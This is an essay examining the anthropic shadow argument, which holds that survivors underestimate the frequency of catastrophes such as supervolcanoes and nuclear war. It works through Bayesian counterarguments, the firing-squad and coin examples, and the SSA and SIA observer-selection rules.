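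Nobody could see vacuum decay coming, because it spreads at the speed of light, so Tegmark and Bostrom used the date the Earth formed to estimate a limit on how often it happens. If regions of space were often sterilised, few planets that formed late would last long enough to have observers, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time and multiplied it by the chance that a region had survived until then. If sterilisation happened more often than once every 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5 percent of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. If it happened more often than about once every 1.1 billion years, fewer than 0.1 percent would.

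They concluded that such cosmic catastrophes strike a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. They put the annual risk from accelerators at no more than one in a trillion, because collisions of the dangerous kind are at least a thousand times as common in nature as in accelerators.

So even people who accept the selection effect can sometimes get a good estimate if they find another source of evidence. But this method works only because many planets have faced the same risks for billions of years. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bound does not cover disasters that need technology, such as nuclear annihilation, and astronomers have no sample of other planets with nuclear arsenals.

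### Which dangers does the 2010 paper cover?

According to Ćirković and colleagues, the shadow lowers our estimate of a hazard if it meets three conditions:

1. It could have destroyed our species or its ancestors.
2. Its true frequency is still quite uncertain.
3. Scientists estimate that frequency largely from records on Earth.

"Anthropic Shadow" lists asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, and extremely strong solar flares as hazards whose past frequency we may underestimate. These don't all meet the conditions for the shadow equally well. Astronomers can watch stars explode harmlessly in other galaxies, which reduces the bias. A collision with a passing black hole is the extreme case. Someone who knew only the Earth's history could say nothing useful about the chance of one tomorrow, but astronomers know roughly what is in our part of the galaxy,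 so according to the paper the shadow hardly affects this estimate.

Supervolcanoes are their best example of a catastrophe that starts on Earth. Some researchers have suggested that the eruption of Toba in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, cut the human population to around a thousand, though Ćirković called this hypothesis speculative in 2007. If it is true, humanity's own record includes a disaster that was nearly severe enough to leave no one to observe it.

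Nuclear war isn't on the list. The paper mentions it only as an example of an existential risk, meaning one that could end intelligent life from Earth or ruin its potential for good. The paper focuses on natural risks and says that it is generally difficult to learn about human-made ones from the statistics of deep history. This must be right, since no selection effect is needed to explain the absence of nuclear war before nuclear weapons existed. The paper makes one exception, for physics disasters of the kind feared at Brookhaven, because nature might cause those too. It considers human-made hazards the more probable threat, but it never says that the peace since 1945 has misled anyone about nuclear war.

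Still, their advice about events that would certainly extinguish humanity is quite general. A reader who believes nuclear war is such an event can apply it unchanged to the Cold War, and many people have done something like that.

### From volcanoes to the Cold War

People were already applying the argument to nuclear war by the time the 2010 paper came out. *anthropics does not work like that*, a LessWrong forum post from about that year, complained that people there treated Cold War near misses as evidence for "quantum immortality", the idea that if the universe keeps splitting into branches, people will always find themselves in a branch where they survived.

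Most versions of the argument don't need many branches. Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013) gives a clear example. People often credit mutually assured destruction, the threat that any nuclear attack would bring a devastating reply, with having kept the peace. On the anthropic view, we can't judge from the peace how well the threat worked. Kaufman compares this to testing a coin while a demon waits to kill everyone if it lands tails. Any survivor will record heads. If the demon kills everyone only 40 percent of the time after tails, survivors will still see too many heads. For a fair coin, the 2010 formula gives an overconfidence parameter of about 1.33, with 37.5 percent of surviving observers seeing tails.

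Some people go further and treat the selection effect as the reason there was no war. *Anthropics doesn’t explain why the Cold War stayed Cold*, a forum post from around 2014, describes a Facebook thread in which somebody wondered why a nuclear war had never happened. The most popular explanation, with 17 likes to the runner-up's four, was that you are "considerably more likely to live in a world" without one.

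The post rightly finds this unconvincing. If somebody turns on a sprinkler next to you and you ask why you are soaked, you want to know who turned it on. The fact that you wouldn't be asking if you were dry doesn't answer that. Similarly, a person who asks why the Cold War never became a nuclear war wants to hear about leaders, weapons and decisions, or that it was luck. A selection effect could at most explain why the people asking are in a lucky world, but it can't explain why nobody launched the missiles.

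A Physics Forums thread, *Selection bias with respect to potentially apocalyptic events*, uses an analogy with 3,600 prisoners in separate cells. If each of them twice faced a five in six chance of death, about a hundred would live. One participant suggested that the world would be in the same position if nuclear war would end all life and there had been a five in six chance of one on two occasions in the twentieth century. The analogy shows that some people can survive very bad odds, but it can't show that the odds were that bad in the Cold War, because the participant assumed the five in six figure.

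Jessica Taylor states the boldest version in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, though only to attack it. It holds that surviving the Cold War isn't evidence of anything, because humanity could have blown itself up in the 1960s in "99% of all possible worlds" and we would still have been born in one where it didn't. The 99 percent is only a possibility. If the argument works, people can't use survival to show that the danger was low, but they also have no new reason to think it was high.

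People usually support that second conclusion with the record of close calls. *nuclear war anthropics*, a forum question from December 2021, concerns a podcast conversation between the writer Julia Galef and the philosopher Toby Ord. Galef's odds for individual Cold War incidents seemed reasonable to the questioner one at a time but too high when combined. The questioner suggested that selection effects distorting the record could explain this. Another possible explanation is that the odds for each incident were too high. Ord had written in *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, that selection effects didn't seem to have distorted the historical record much, but that only a handful of papers had looked at the matter.

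*A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin and two anonymous co-authors, 2022) includes nuclear war among the catastrophes that people may have underestimated because of the anthropic shadow, alongside collider accidents and an alien invasion. The paper is mostly about the climate. Turchin argues that if the Earth has been lucky for a long time, some disaster may be overdue, like a balloon about to burst, and a small human action could be the pin. This argument suits a natural system that has been building up pressure for millions of years, but it fits nuclear weapons poorly because they did not exist before 1945.

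The broadest form of the argument now also covers laboratory leaks of dangerous germs. Its proponents say that nobody in a surviving world could tell whether that world had been slightly or extremely lucky.

The stakes are much higher when the argument is applied to the Cold War instead of geology. Turchin imagines a catastrophe that sterilises planets like ours with a half-life of 100 million years. The Earth would have had only about a one in 35 trillion chance of lasting this long, so the shadow would be enormous. Yet the chance of such a catastrophe in the next century would still be less than one in a million. Natural risks can therefore be far larger than we would estimate from the record and still be too small to worry most people. The nuclear record is only 77 years long, and if it provides no evidence about the danger, the risk could be 5 or 10 percent a year.

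### What the nuclear version has to assume

The argument first requires that a nuclear war would have left no observers. The participant on Physics Forums states this as an assumption. The Facebook commenters did not address it, since they were discussing a "fullscale nuclear war" rather than human extinction. Kaufman thinks it is false. He expected a war between the superpowers to kill billions but leave many people alive, and he says the selection effect weakens as the number of survivors grows.

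In the coin-toss case in the table above, the overconfidence parameter would be about 50 if humanity had only a 1 percent chance of surviving a nuclear war. With a 99 percent chance, it would be 1.005, and the effect would be too small to matter.

The assumption is also harder to satisfy for nuclear war than for a supervolcano. In Ćirković's version of the model, a prehistoric disaster counts as fatal even if plenty of life survives, so long as it diverts evolution from the path that led to humans. By 1949 there were already more than two billion humans, and a war would have had to kill almost all of them to leave nobody who could report it.

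Some defenders therefore extend the argument to wars that wouldn't cause extinction. One commenter on *nuclear war anthropics* argues that a large war would destroy universities and leave people too busy surviving to discuss selection effects. The commenter guesses that after a war with a billion deaths, a tenth as many people would be interested in the subject. That may be so, but survivors would know there had been a nuclear war whether or not they were interested in anthropics.

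The argument also requires that the peaceful record be our main evidence about the risk. In the 2010 paper, the shadow matters most where scientists have little evidence except traces on Earth, and it hardly matters for black holes because there is so much other evidence. Nuclear war falls somewhere in between. Historians can read what Soviet and American leaders said to each other in private, and engineers can examine how the warheads and warning systems worked. This evidence isn't perfectly free of selection, since it all comes from a world that survived, but a faulty switch on a bomb is just as faulty whether or not the bomb went off. Historians can also use the archives to check Mueller's view that Soviet leaders never wanted a war with the West, without counting years of peace.

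The shadow argument, if it succeeded, would make little difference to the estimates of anyone who relies mostly on that sort of evidence or who thought the risk was low to begin with. It matters most to people who started out very worried. Someone whose broad prior in 1949 averaged a 10 percent risk per year would still estimate the risk at 10 percent today, instead of the 1.1 percent that the years of peace would otherwise justify.

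## Is survival still evidence if nobody could have observed the alternative?

In *Anthropics made easy?*, Armstrong blames the wrong answers he collected about the Cold War on a mix-up between two probabilities. It is true that we could only be discussing the Cold War if humanity survived it, and Armstrong writes this as

P(survival | conversation, safe) = P(survival | conversation, dangerous) = 1

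But these are probabilities that humanity survived, which nobody doubts. People want to know how likely it is that the Cold War was safe, given that humanity survived it, and Bayes's theorem has a different formula for that:

P(safe | survival) = P(safe) × P(survival | safe) ÷ P(survival)

Humanity was more likely to survive a safe Cold War than a dangerous one. So P(survival | safe) is greater than P(survival), and P(safe | survival) must be greater than P(safe). Suppose you start with even odds that the Cold War was safe or dangerous, and that humanity had a 99 percent chance of surviving a safe one and a 50 percent chance of surviving a dangerous one. The overall chance of survival is then 74.5 percent, and your confidence that the Cold War was safe should rise from 50 percent to about 66 percent.

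One reader of the post got a different answer by asking how likely a person living after the Cold War is to find that humanity survived, which is certain whether the period was safe or dangerous. Another reader replied that such people already know they survived, so they learn nothing from finding it out again. He gave the example of a game show where six contestants face a safer challenge, which half get through, and six face a dangerous one, which a third get through. A reporter who interviews only the five winners will still find that three of them, or 60 percent, had the safer challenge, although the two groups started out equal.

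(Armstrong later marked the rest of his post, a general recipe for this kind of probability, as obsolete. The Cold War proof comes before that part.)

A defender of the anthropic shadow can still resist the proof, which requires P(survival) to be less than one, by refusing to supply such a number. He has known that he exists for as long as he has known anything, so he could never have given humanity's survival a probability of 74.5 percent. Most of Thomas's paper argues that this refusal is a mistake.

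### Jack, Jill and the barking dog

Thomas slightly extends the 2010 supervolcano model. His Earth has one inhabitant in each generation. Before each generation there is a chance P of an eruption, and life has a chance Q of surviving each eruption. Jack is the nth inhabitant, for some large n. He knows Q but not P. He checks the geological record and finds that eruptions came before a fraction f of the generations, and that life survived them all. Thomas claims that Jack should become confident that P is close to f, just as he would after flipping a coin many times and counting the heads.

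To show this, Thomas begins with an actual coin and changes one thing at a time until he arrives at Jack.

Jacob wants to know how biased a coin is. Whenever his dog, Gemma, sees it land heads, there is a known chance, 1 − q, that she barks. Suppose q is 10 percent, and Jacob gets 10 heads in 110 flips without Gemma barking once. The chance of her staying quiet through ten heads is one in ten billion, so her silence is very surprising. But that chance is the same whether the coin is fair or heavily biased, because her barking depends only on how many heads she sees. Once Jacob has counted the heads, her silence gives him no more information about the coin, and he should still estimate the chance of heads at about 1 in 11.

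Jill, a hypothetical contemporary of Jack's, lives on Mars, where there are no supervolcanoes, and knows all about the Earth. For her, an eruption is like a coin landing heads, and a fatal eruption is like a bark. She can count the eruptions on Earth as Jacob counted heads, and she also finds that P is probably close to f. She could have observed any of the possible histories, because she would have been alive to see a dead Earth through her telescope.

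One awkward difference between Jill and Jacob is that the number of people who ever exist depends on eruptions but not on Gemma. Some philosophers think this matters, because a person who doesn't yet know who he is should expect to be in a world with many people. Thomas admits that his handling of this step will be controversial. He thinks that in normal situations people should match their confidence to the known chances. For example, someone who knows a coin has a 30 percent chance of landing heads should be 30 percent confident that it will. It would be very odd if people had to work out how a coin flip might affect the future population before they could decide how confident to be.

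The last step, from Jill to Jack, bears most directly on the anthropic shadow. Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his past. But suppose he and Jill share everything else they know, including how eruptions work, how many there have been, and that Jack is the nth Earthling and Jill the nth Martian. The only thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is "I am Jack". Given all that they share, he could only have been Jack or Jill, and these are equally likely whatever P is. So when he learns that he is Jack, he learns nothing about volcanoes. If Jill should be confident that P is close to f, so should he.

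Thomas rejects the stubborn defender's reply that Jack always knew the Earth had survived, while Jill had to find out. On Thomas's view, Jack knows it from geology and from how his world works, just as Jill does, and before Jack knew anything, he might have turned out to be Jill.

Thomas makes a related point about Sarah, who fished with a net that had six-inch holes and learned nothing about small fish. Suppose someone who knew the pond had designed her net to catch every fish in it. The big holes would then be good evidence that there are no small fish. Sarah could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone doesn't determine how much she learns. She also has to ask whether the holes are evidence. Jack has to ask the same about being the nth Earthling, because he is more likely to exist if eruptions are rare.

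Thomas's argument seems right. Rejecting it means accepting that two people with the same facts about the Earth's volcanoes should keep disagreeing about how often they erupt, however long they talk, just because one of them lives on Earth.

### Where the factor of 5.5 comes from

If Thomas is right, survivors should not multiply their estimates by 5.5. In the 2010 example, an eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in each period and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving one, so survivors find eruptions in only about 1 in 11 periods. If Jack finds one eruption in 11 periods, should he conclude that the true chance is 50 percent?

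We can check by working out how probable his record is under each hypothesis:

| | If the chance of an eruption is 1 in 11 | If it is 1 in 2 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all eleven periods | 39% | 0.14% | 281 in favour of 1 in 11 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that humanity survived | 9.9% | 39% | 3.9 in favour of 1 in 2 |
| Humanity survives and there was exactly one eruption | 3.9% | 0.054% | 72 in favour of 1 in 11 |

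Thomas makes three claims, which match the rows of the table. Long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare. Given that humanity survived, the eruptions that did occur are evidence that the chance of an eruption is higher than their observed frequency. These two effects cancel, so the whole record supports a chance close to the observed frequency.

Someone who looks only at the middle row will pick one in two. In fact, no other value makes that row higher. In general, the value that does this is

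f ÷ (q + (1 − q) × f)

With f = 1/11 and q = 0.1, this comes to 0.5, which is 5.5 times the frequency Jack observed. So the factor of 5.5 is correct if Jack estimates the chance from the eruptions after setting aside everything he learned by surviving. But he has no good reason to set that aside. If the chance were one in two, humanity would have survived eleven periods only about once in 700 tries.

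The bottom row also shows why the deadliness of the eruptions doesn't matter. If eruptions were harmless, both percentages in that row would be ten times as large, and the likelihood ratio would still be 72.

Thomas calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect. The standard example is a doctor who sees a negative test result and declares a patient healthy because sick people rarely test negative. If the patient was almost certainly sick before the test, he may well still be sick. Similarly, Jack was confident that eruptions were rare before he counted them, because he knew that humanity had survived. The count should raise his estimate from a very low starting point to about 1 in 11.

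The nuclear record is simpler because the count is zero. If a nuclear war were certain to kill everyone, the middle row would be 100 percent in both columns, and all the evidence would be in the top row. Someone who refused to count survival as evidence would then have none left, while someone who counted it would get exactly the ordinary calculation from the years of peace, which favours an annual risk of 1 percent over one of 10 percent by about 1,500 to one.

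Thomas finds the same slip in two other papers. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated the natural risk of human extinction from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived about 200,000 years. Surviving that long is about a million times more probable if the annual risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. But they worried that a species might need a very long time to produce anyone who can date fossils, in which case anyone who checks will find a long past. They therefore also calculated how strong the evidence is if we take it as given that humans became observers at some point. In the extreme case, where observers have only just appeared, the long past is no evidence about the risk. Thomas objects that the appearance of observers is itself evidence of a low risk, because a species has to survive long enough to produce them. When he includes that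 evidence, the factor is again a million.

Tegmark and Bostrom treated the evolution of observers in the same way to avoid a bias, but this made their estimate worse. They calculated a limit of one vacuum decay every 2.5 billion years. Thomas counts our survival as ordinary evidence and gets a tighter limit of one every 4.5 billion years at the same level of confidence.

Crisford (2022) had already described the same cancellation in *Against Anthropic Shadow*. In his version, a disaster never kills anyone but sometimes turns the sky permanently from blue to green. People who still have a blue sky have, on average, had fewer disasters than people in general. They should not raise their estimate of how common disasters are to make up for this, because a blue sky is also evidence that disasters are rare.

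A commenter replied that a fair comparison would use worms that can't live under a green sky. The worms would have to take the blue sky as given and consider only the remaining evidence. The commenter later withdrew this argument, but it shows that a defender of the anthropic shadow has to reason as if his own existence were guaranteed.

### The firing squad

Philosophers were arguing about that premise long before anyone named the anthropic shadow, mostly in debates about whether God exists. The constants of physics seem to fall within the narrow range that allows life. Some people take this as evidence that somebody designed the universe. Others reply that it shouldn't surprise us, since we could hardly have observed a universe without life.

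The philosopher John Leslie answered that reply with a story in his book *Universes* (1989). Fifty expert marksmen line up to shoot a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner might say that if they hadn't missed, he wouldn't be there to think about it. This is true, but it would be ridiculous for him to stop there and not suspect that they missed on purpose.

Richard Swinburne, a philosopher who defends the design argument, told a similar story in which a kidnapper locks his victim in a room with a machine that shuffles ten packs of cards and draws one card from each. Unless every card is the ace of hearts, the machine will explode and kill the victim before he sees what it drew. The machine draws ten aces of hearts. The odds against this with a fair machine are about 145 million billion to one, so the victim should conclude that somebody rigged it, even though he couldn't have seen any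 other draw.

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, took the other side in the early 2000s. He argued that the prisoner has to take his own survival as given when he compares the two explanations. The probability that he is alive is then one whether or not the marksmen meant to miss, so his likelihood ratio is also one. On this view, the prisoner can't treat his survival as evidence, though a bystander who was never in danger can.

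This position is hard to accept. Suppose the prisoner and the bystander talk afterwards, with the same facts about the marksmen, the rifles and the distance. The bystander says that the squad must have missed on purpose, and the prisoner has to answer that this is a good inference for her but not for him. They are in the same situation as Jack and Jill.

Jonathan Weisberg replied in 2005 that Sober was wrong about which information to treat as background. The prisoner can take it as given that *if* he observes anything after the shots, he will observe that he is alive. That is a feature of the set-up, like the holes in Sarah's net. But his observing anything at all is a result of what happened, and it is far more probable if the marksmen meant to miss.

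Crisford makes the same point with two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at your head, pull the trigger and survive. If survival is no evidence, you still have no idea which gun you picked, and you should be indifferent between keeping it and switching for a second round. But if you plan to keep the same gun, you have about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, since you only have to pick the safer gun at the start. If you plan to switch, you have about a 0.1 percent chance, because you are sure to use the dangerous gun once. Crisford admits that this doesn't strictly prove that it's wrong to treat existence as guaranteed, but it does show that people who act on probabilities calculated that way will do very badly.

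Critics of the shadow therefore have to assume that a person's own survival is evidence like any other, and was less likely if the danger was greater. Its defenders have to assume that survivors must treat their survival as certain, even when somebody else with the same facts would be right to learn from it. The critics' assumption is much more plausible. The defenders also have to limit their assumption to the past, because they usually worry a great deal about the next war, and they would have no reason to if their future existence were guaranteed too.

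### Planning ahead

Critics also argue that shadow reasoning fails on reflection, because a person who planned ahead would tell his future self not to use it.

Suppose someone is going to flip a coin repeatedly, and you will die if it ever lands heads. The coin is either fair or has tails on both sides, and you think these are equally likely. Before each flip you announce a probability of heads, and a bookmaker pays your sister £1,000 minus £1,000 times the square of your error, whether or not you live. You want to decide in advance what to announce if the first seven flips all land tails.

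On shadow reasoning, you will have learned nothing by then, so you should still give the two coins even odds and announce 25 percent. But seven tails in a row are certain with the two-tailed coin and have only a 1 in 128 chance with the fair one. The announcement that would earn your sister the most money on average is 1 in 258, or about 0.4 percent, which is exactly what ordinary updating gives. Telling your future self to announce 25 percent instead would cost your sister about £30 on that flip alone, averaged over every way the game could go.

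Your death has no special effect on the probabilities. The calculation would be the same if heads ended the game and sent you home instead of killing you.

A defender of the anthropic shadow might reply that even if survival is evidence, it is useless for making decisions. In a game where the odds are the same in every round and losing ends the game, survivors never have a reason to change their strategy. Surviving makes the game look safer, so players who were right to start should continue, and the others should never have started.

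This is true of that game, but it doesn't follow that they should keep the same beliefs. It also stops being true if somebody forces you to play the first five rounds and then lets you choose. You might have refused at the start but reasonably agree to a sixth round after surviving five. Humanity is in roughly this position with nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone alive today chose to run the risks of 1962, but governments now have to decide how much they will give up to reduce the remaining risk.

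However, the planning argument applies only if someone was alive before the danger began and could have made a plan. The prisoner was alive before the marksmen fired, so he could have worked out in advance what it would mean if they all missed. No one was alive before the universe had its constants. Someone could therefore agree with Leslie about the prisoner and with Sober about the universe.

The Cold War falls in between. A woman born in 1940 could have estimated the risk of nuclear war before the Cuban missile crisis, and her survival should have changed her estimate. Her daughter, born in 1970, could not have done that, and would probably never have existed if there had been an all-out nuclear war in 1962. But the daughter can read the same books about the crisis, and her mother knows nothing relevant that she doesn't. If the daughter denies that the outcome is evidence, she has to claim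 that it is evidence for her mother but not for her. It makes more sense for her to agree with her mother. Thomas's Jack was also born after all the eruptions, and this didn't give him a reason to disagree with Jill.

### Turchin's defence

Turchin defends the anthropic shadow against an objection that Armstrong raised in a blog comment. The objection starts with two groups of 100 planets, one safe and one dangerous. Every planet in the safe group survives, but only one in the dangerous group does. A survivor who doesn't know which group she is in should think she is about 100 times more likely to be in the safe one. On this argument, people are unlikely to find themselves in a world that needed a lot of luck to survive.

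Turchin accepts this arithmetic but thinks it has limits. One is that there may be no safe group. Comets may have brought Earth its water, and an asteroid probably had to kill the dinosaurs before mammals could take over, so perhaps every planet with intelligent life also has dangerous comets and asteroids nearby. He also suggests that some conditions might both help life and threaten it. If stars are packed closely together, for example, life can spread between them more easily, but collisions and nearby exploding stars are more common.

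He supports his other objection with a numerical example. Suppose there are 10,000 dangerous planets, each with a 1 percent chance of surviving, and only 10 safe ones. About 100 of the dangerous planets will survive, along with all 10 safe ones, so most survivors will live on dangerous planets.

This is correct, but it doesn't show that survival isn't evidence. Dangerous planets outnumbered safe ones by 1,000 to one at the start and 10 to one at the end. Survival shifted the odds towards safe planets by a factor of 100, the same as in Armstrong's example, but that wasn't enough to overcome the initial imbalance. Turchin's other objections are also reasons to expect a lot of danger before we look at the record. Someone with good reasons of that kind should stay worried after a long run of peace, but they need evidence for that prior other than the fact that they survived.

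About 55 million years ago, the Earth warmed by at least 8 degrees and later cooled again. Turchin says that we can't take comfort from this, because there may have been a 99 percent chance that the warming would run away and kill everything, and we could only ever observe the history in which it didn't. That could be so, but someone who initially thought a 99 percent chance of disaster and a 1 percent chance were equally likely should, after learning that life survived, give the 99 percent figure only about a 1 percent probability. Turchin also has a better reason for caution, which doesn't depend on the anthropic shadow. The oceans and continents were different then, and humans are warming the planet much faster.

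Turchin accepts that large amounts of luck are implausible in some cases. He thinks Armstrong's objection is strong against extreme claims, such as the idea that empty space collapses every 10,000 years. But he guesses that the objection may not rule out underestimating a natural risk by a factor of about ten.

Turchin concedes much more about nuclear war. He compares three hypotheses, on which a nuclear war typically comes 10, 100 or 1,000 years after the invention of the bomb. He says that if the typical time were 10 years, we would be unlikely to find ourselves more than 75 years in without a war. If his figures are median times and the risk is constant, the chance of 75 years without a war is about 0.6 percent on the 10-year hypothesis and 59 percent on the 100-year one. The absence of war therefore favours the 100-year hypothesis over the 10-year one by a factor of about 108. He also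 prefers 100 years to 1,000, but for a different reason. On the longer timescale, it would be surprising to find ourselves so near the beginning.

Turchin, who defends the anthropic shadow for volcanoes and climate, treats the absence of nuclear war as evidence against a very high risk of it. He and Thomas disagree much less about the Cold War than about the Earth's distant past.

### Existence as ordinary evidence

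People still use shadow reasoning despite Thomas's paper. Karlin's *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (2025) takes the traditional idea as given and extends it to the near future. A commenter on the post called this a belief in magic under a new name. One answer to Karlin is that Jack still had good evidence about how often volcanoes erupt, even though he couldn't have found traces of a fatal eruption.

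Other recent work treats existence as one more piece of data. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that this kind of inference has the same structure for any set of things, not just observers, when we are unsure how they were selected. Gemma's silence and Crisford's blue sky are good examples, since neither has anything to do with whether anyone exists.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, go further and build existence into the calculation. They are interested in life on other planets and don't discuss nuclear war, but their method speaks directly to the disputed premise. A person they call Alice wants to learn about the universe from her own situation, and they write the probability of her evidence as

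P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected | Alice exists)

"Selected" means that Alice is the one doing the reasoning, as if someone had drawn her at random from everyone who exists. The chance that she is selected depends on whom we count as a possible Alice, but her existence enters the calculation separately.

Brewer and colleagues also point out that anyone who leaves out the probability of existing must already have allowed for it in the prior. This is a serious problem for the stubborn defender, who says he can't learn anything from his existence because he has always known about it. He may skip the update, but then he can't start with the odds a worried person would have given in 1949, because those odds don't yet account for humanity surviving to 2026. If he has always known that fact, his starting odds should already be lower, and he gets the same answer as Thomas.

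Brewer and colleagues explain their method with a computer simulation of a universe. If people arise, the program picks one at random and prints her details. If nobody arises, it prints a message saying so. Nobody inside an empty simulation could read that message, but it is still a possible output. If a dangerous setting produces the message more often than a safe one, a printout of someone's details is evidence for the safe setting.

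## Does the answer depend on many worlds or on how observers are counted?

The program that Brewer and colleagues imagined simulates one universe and prints somebody's details if anyone exists in it. If it instead simulated a million universes, all with the same setting, and printed one person's details, even a very dangerous setting would leave somebody alive somewhere. The printout would then look like much weaker evidence about the setting. Some people think we are in that position. They argue that if there are many worlds, a few were bound to get through the Cold War however dangerous it was, and we could only be living in one of those.

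Whether this works depends on how the program chooses its person. Philosophers reason about that choice with two main rules, which sometimes give very different answers.

### Two rules and a prison

Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were a random draw from the observers who actually exist. Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), your own existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper about why we see no aliens, describes SIA as a draw from all possible observers and SSA as a draw from only the actual ones.

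*How to Select Observers* (Garisto, 2020) uses a prison with cellblocks of two and six cells to sort out puzzles of this kind. In a slightly changed version, a warden flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, he fills the small block with two prisoners, in cells 1 and 2. If it lands tails, he fills the large block with six, in cells 1 to 6. You wake up in one of the cells and can't yet see the number on the door. How likely is it that you are in the small block?

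On SSA the answer is 50 percent. There would have been prisoners whichever way the coin landed, so you learn nothing about the coin by waking up as one. On SIA the answer is 25 percent, because the large block has three times as many prisoners.

Then you look at the door and see that you are in cell 2. Your chance of being there was one in two in the small block and one in six in the large one, so seeing the number triples the odds that you are in the small block. Someone using SSA goes from 50 to 75 percent confidence in the small block. Someone using SIA, who started at three to one against it, ends at even odds.

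*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) explains the difference by what would have happened if you hadn't been the prisoner in cell 2. Under SSA, you would have been some other prisoner, but under SIA, you wouldn't have existed.

SSA also needs a *reference class*, the group from which you imagine being drawn. It could include every conscious being or only people exactly like you, and philosophers have not agreed on how to choose. The choice can change the answer. If you count only prisoners in cells 1 and 2, your chance of being in cell 2 is one in two in either block, so your cell number is no longer evidence about which block you are in. SIA largely avoids this problem, but Ćirković rejected the arguments for it in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, years before he helped to name the anthropic shadow. He also complained there that the question of what counts as an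 observer had been plaguing the whole field.

Both rules have uncomfortable consequences. Suppose the total number of humans in all of history is equally likely to be a billion or a trillion, and you know that you are among the first billion, which puts you in the position of the prisoner in cell 2. Under SSA, you should favour the smaller total by a thousand to one, so humanity will probably end soon. This is the *doomsday argument*. SIA cancels it, because your existence was a thousand times more likely if the total is a trillion, but it does so by favouring any theory with more people simply because it has more people. Garisto calls this a "kludge factor".

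So if survival were evidence under only one of these rules, the evidence would be shaky.

### One world with a Cold War

In *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, Jessica Taylor applies both rules to a simple model of the Cold War. There is one inhabited world, and its latent nuclear risk is either high or low. A cold war would have a 99 percent chance of killing everyone if the risk is high and a 10 percent chance if it is low. The four combinations of high or low risk, with or without a cold war, are equally likely. A billion people live before the time of the cold war, and another billion live after it unless humanity has died out.

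Picture the possibilities as 400 equally likely histories, only one of which is real:

| | Humanity dies out | Humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, cold war | 99 | 1 |
| Low risk, cold war | 10 | 90 |
| High risk, no cold war | 0 | 100 |
| Low risk, no cold war | 0 | 100 |

We know that there was a Cold War and that we live after it. Only 91 of the 400 histories fit this evidence, and the risk was low in 90 of them. Under SSA, we also have to consider the chance that a random person in each of these histories lives after the war. That chance is one half in all 91, so the odds stay at 90 to 1 in favor of low risk. The probability that the risk was high has fallen from 50 percent to 1.1 percent.

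SIA starts from different odds. Histories that end in extinction contain half as many people, so they get half the weight, and most of them are high-risk. The probability of high risk before considering the Cold War is therefore 43.6 percent instead of 50. But the same 91 histories remain at the end, each with two billion people, so the odds are again 90 to 1.

SIA and SSA start from different priors but reach the same odds here, because SIA's prior already includes some of the evidence. Under SIA, the odds start at about 1.3 to 1 in favour of low risk, and learning that we live after the Cold War shifts them by a further factor of about 70. Under SSA, the odds start even and shift by the full factor of 90. Taylor points out that the two rules can give different answers only if the histories that are still possible have different populations. Replacing 99 and 10 percent with other figures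 would change the factor of 90, but both rules would still give the same result.

In practice the populations might well differ. A world with a high latent risk may survive one cold war and die in the next, leaving fewer people in total. In a 2024 online discussion of Thomas's paper, a commenter named Trammell considered a planet that has either a 50 percent or a 10 percent chance of dying at the end of each year. You start out thinking these equally likely. One person lives in each year, and you are the person in year two. If the planet can last two years at most, both SIA and SSA lower the probability of the higher risk to 36 percent. If it can last three, SIA still gives 36 percent but SSA gives 40, because under SSA you are more likely to be in year two if the planet lasts two years than if it lasts three, which slightly favours the higher risk.

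Under both rules, survival is evidence of low risk, but the size of the effect differs. Neither rule leaves the probability anywhere near 50 percent.

### Every outcome at once

Now suppose that every outcome of the Cold War happens somewhere. A great many worlds each have a Cold War, with the same unknown risk, either 99 percent or 10 percent. For every hundred worlds, 100 billion people live before the war. If the risk is 99 percent, one of the hundred worlds survives, and a billion people live after the war. If it is 10 percent, ninety worlds survive, and 90 billion people live after the war.

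A random person in this collection usually has fewer catastrophes behind her than the true risk would suggest, as *Are There Many Worlds?* (2014) points out for large universes in general. As with Jack's eruptions, that alone is no reason for her to raise her estimate. To find out what survivors should think, we have to compare how likely their position is under each level of risk:

| Rule | If the risk is high | If the risk is low | Ratio in favour of low risk |
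|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, counting everybody | 1% of people live after the war | 47% do | 48 to 1 |
| SSA, counting only people after the war | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |
| SIA | 1 billion people live after the war | 90 billion do | 90 to 1 |

On SSA with everybody in the reference class, survival is still strong evidence, because a random person is very unlikely to live after the Cold War if nearly all the worlds were destroyed in it. SIA gives 90 to 1 as before, because each person who lives after the war is another chance for you to exist.

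The anthropic shadow applies again in the middle row. If you could only have been someone who lives after the Cold War, you were certain to find that your world had survived it, whether ninety worlds in a hundred survived or only one. Your world's survival is therefore not evidence about how likely survival was, and someone who started at 50 percent stays there.

The top row gives 48 instead of 90 because of the doomsday argument. A woman living before the Cold War who used SSA would favour high risk over low risk by about 1.9 to 1, because people in her position make up 99 percent of everybody if humanity dies out in most worlds, but only 53 percent if it survives in most. If she then lived through the war, she would favour low risk by 48 to 1, so her odds would shift by a factor of 90, the same as in the single world.

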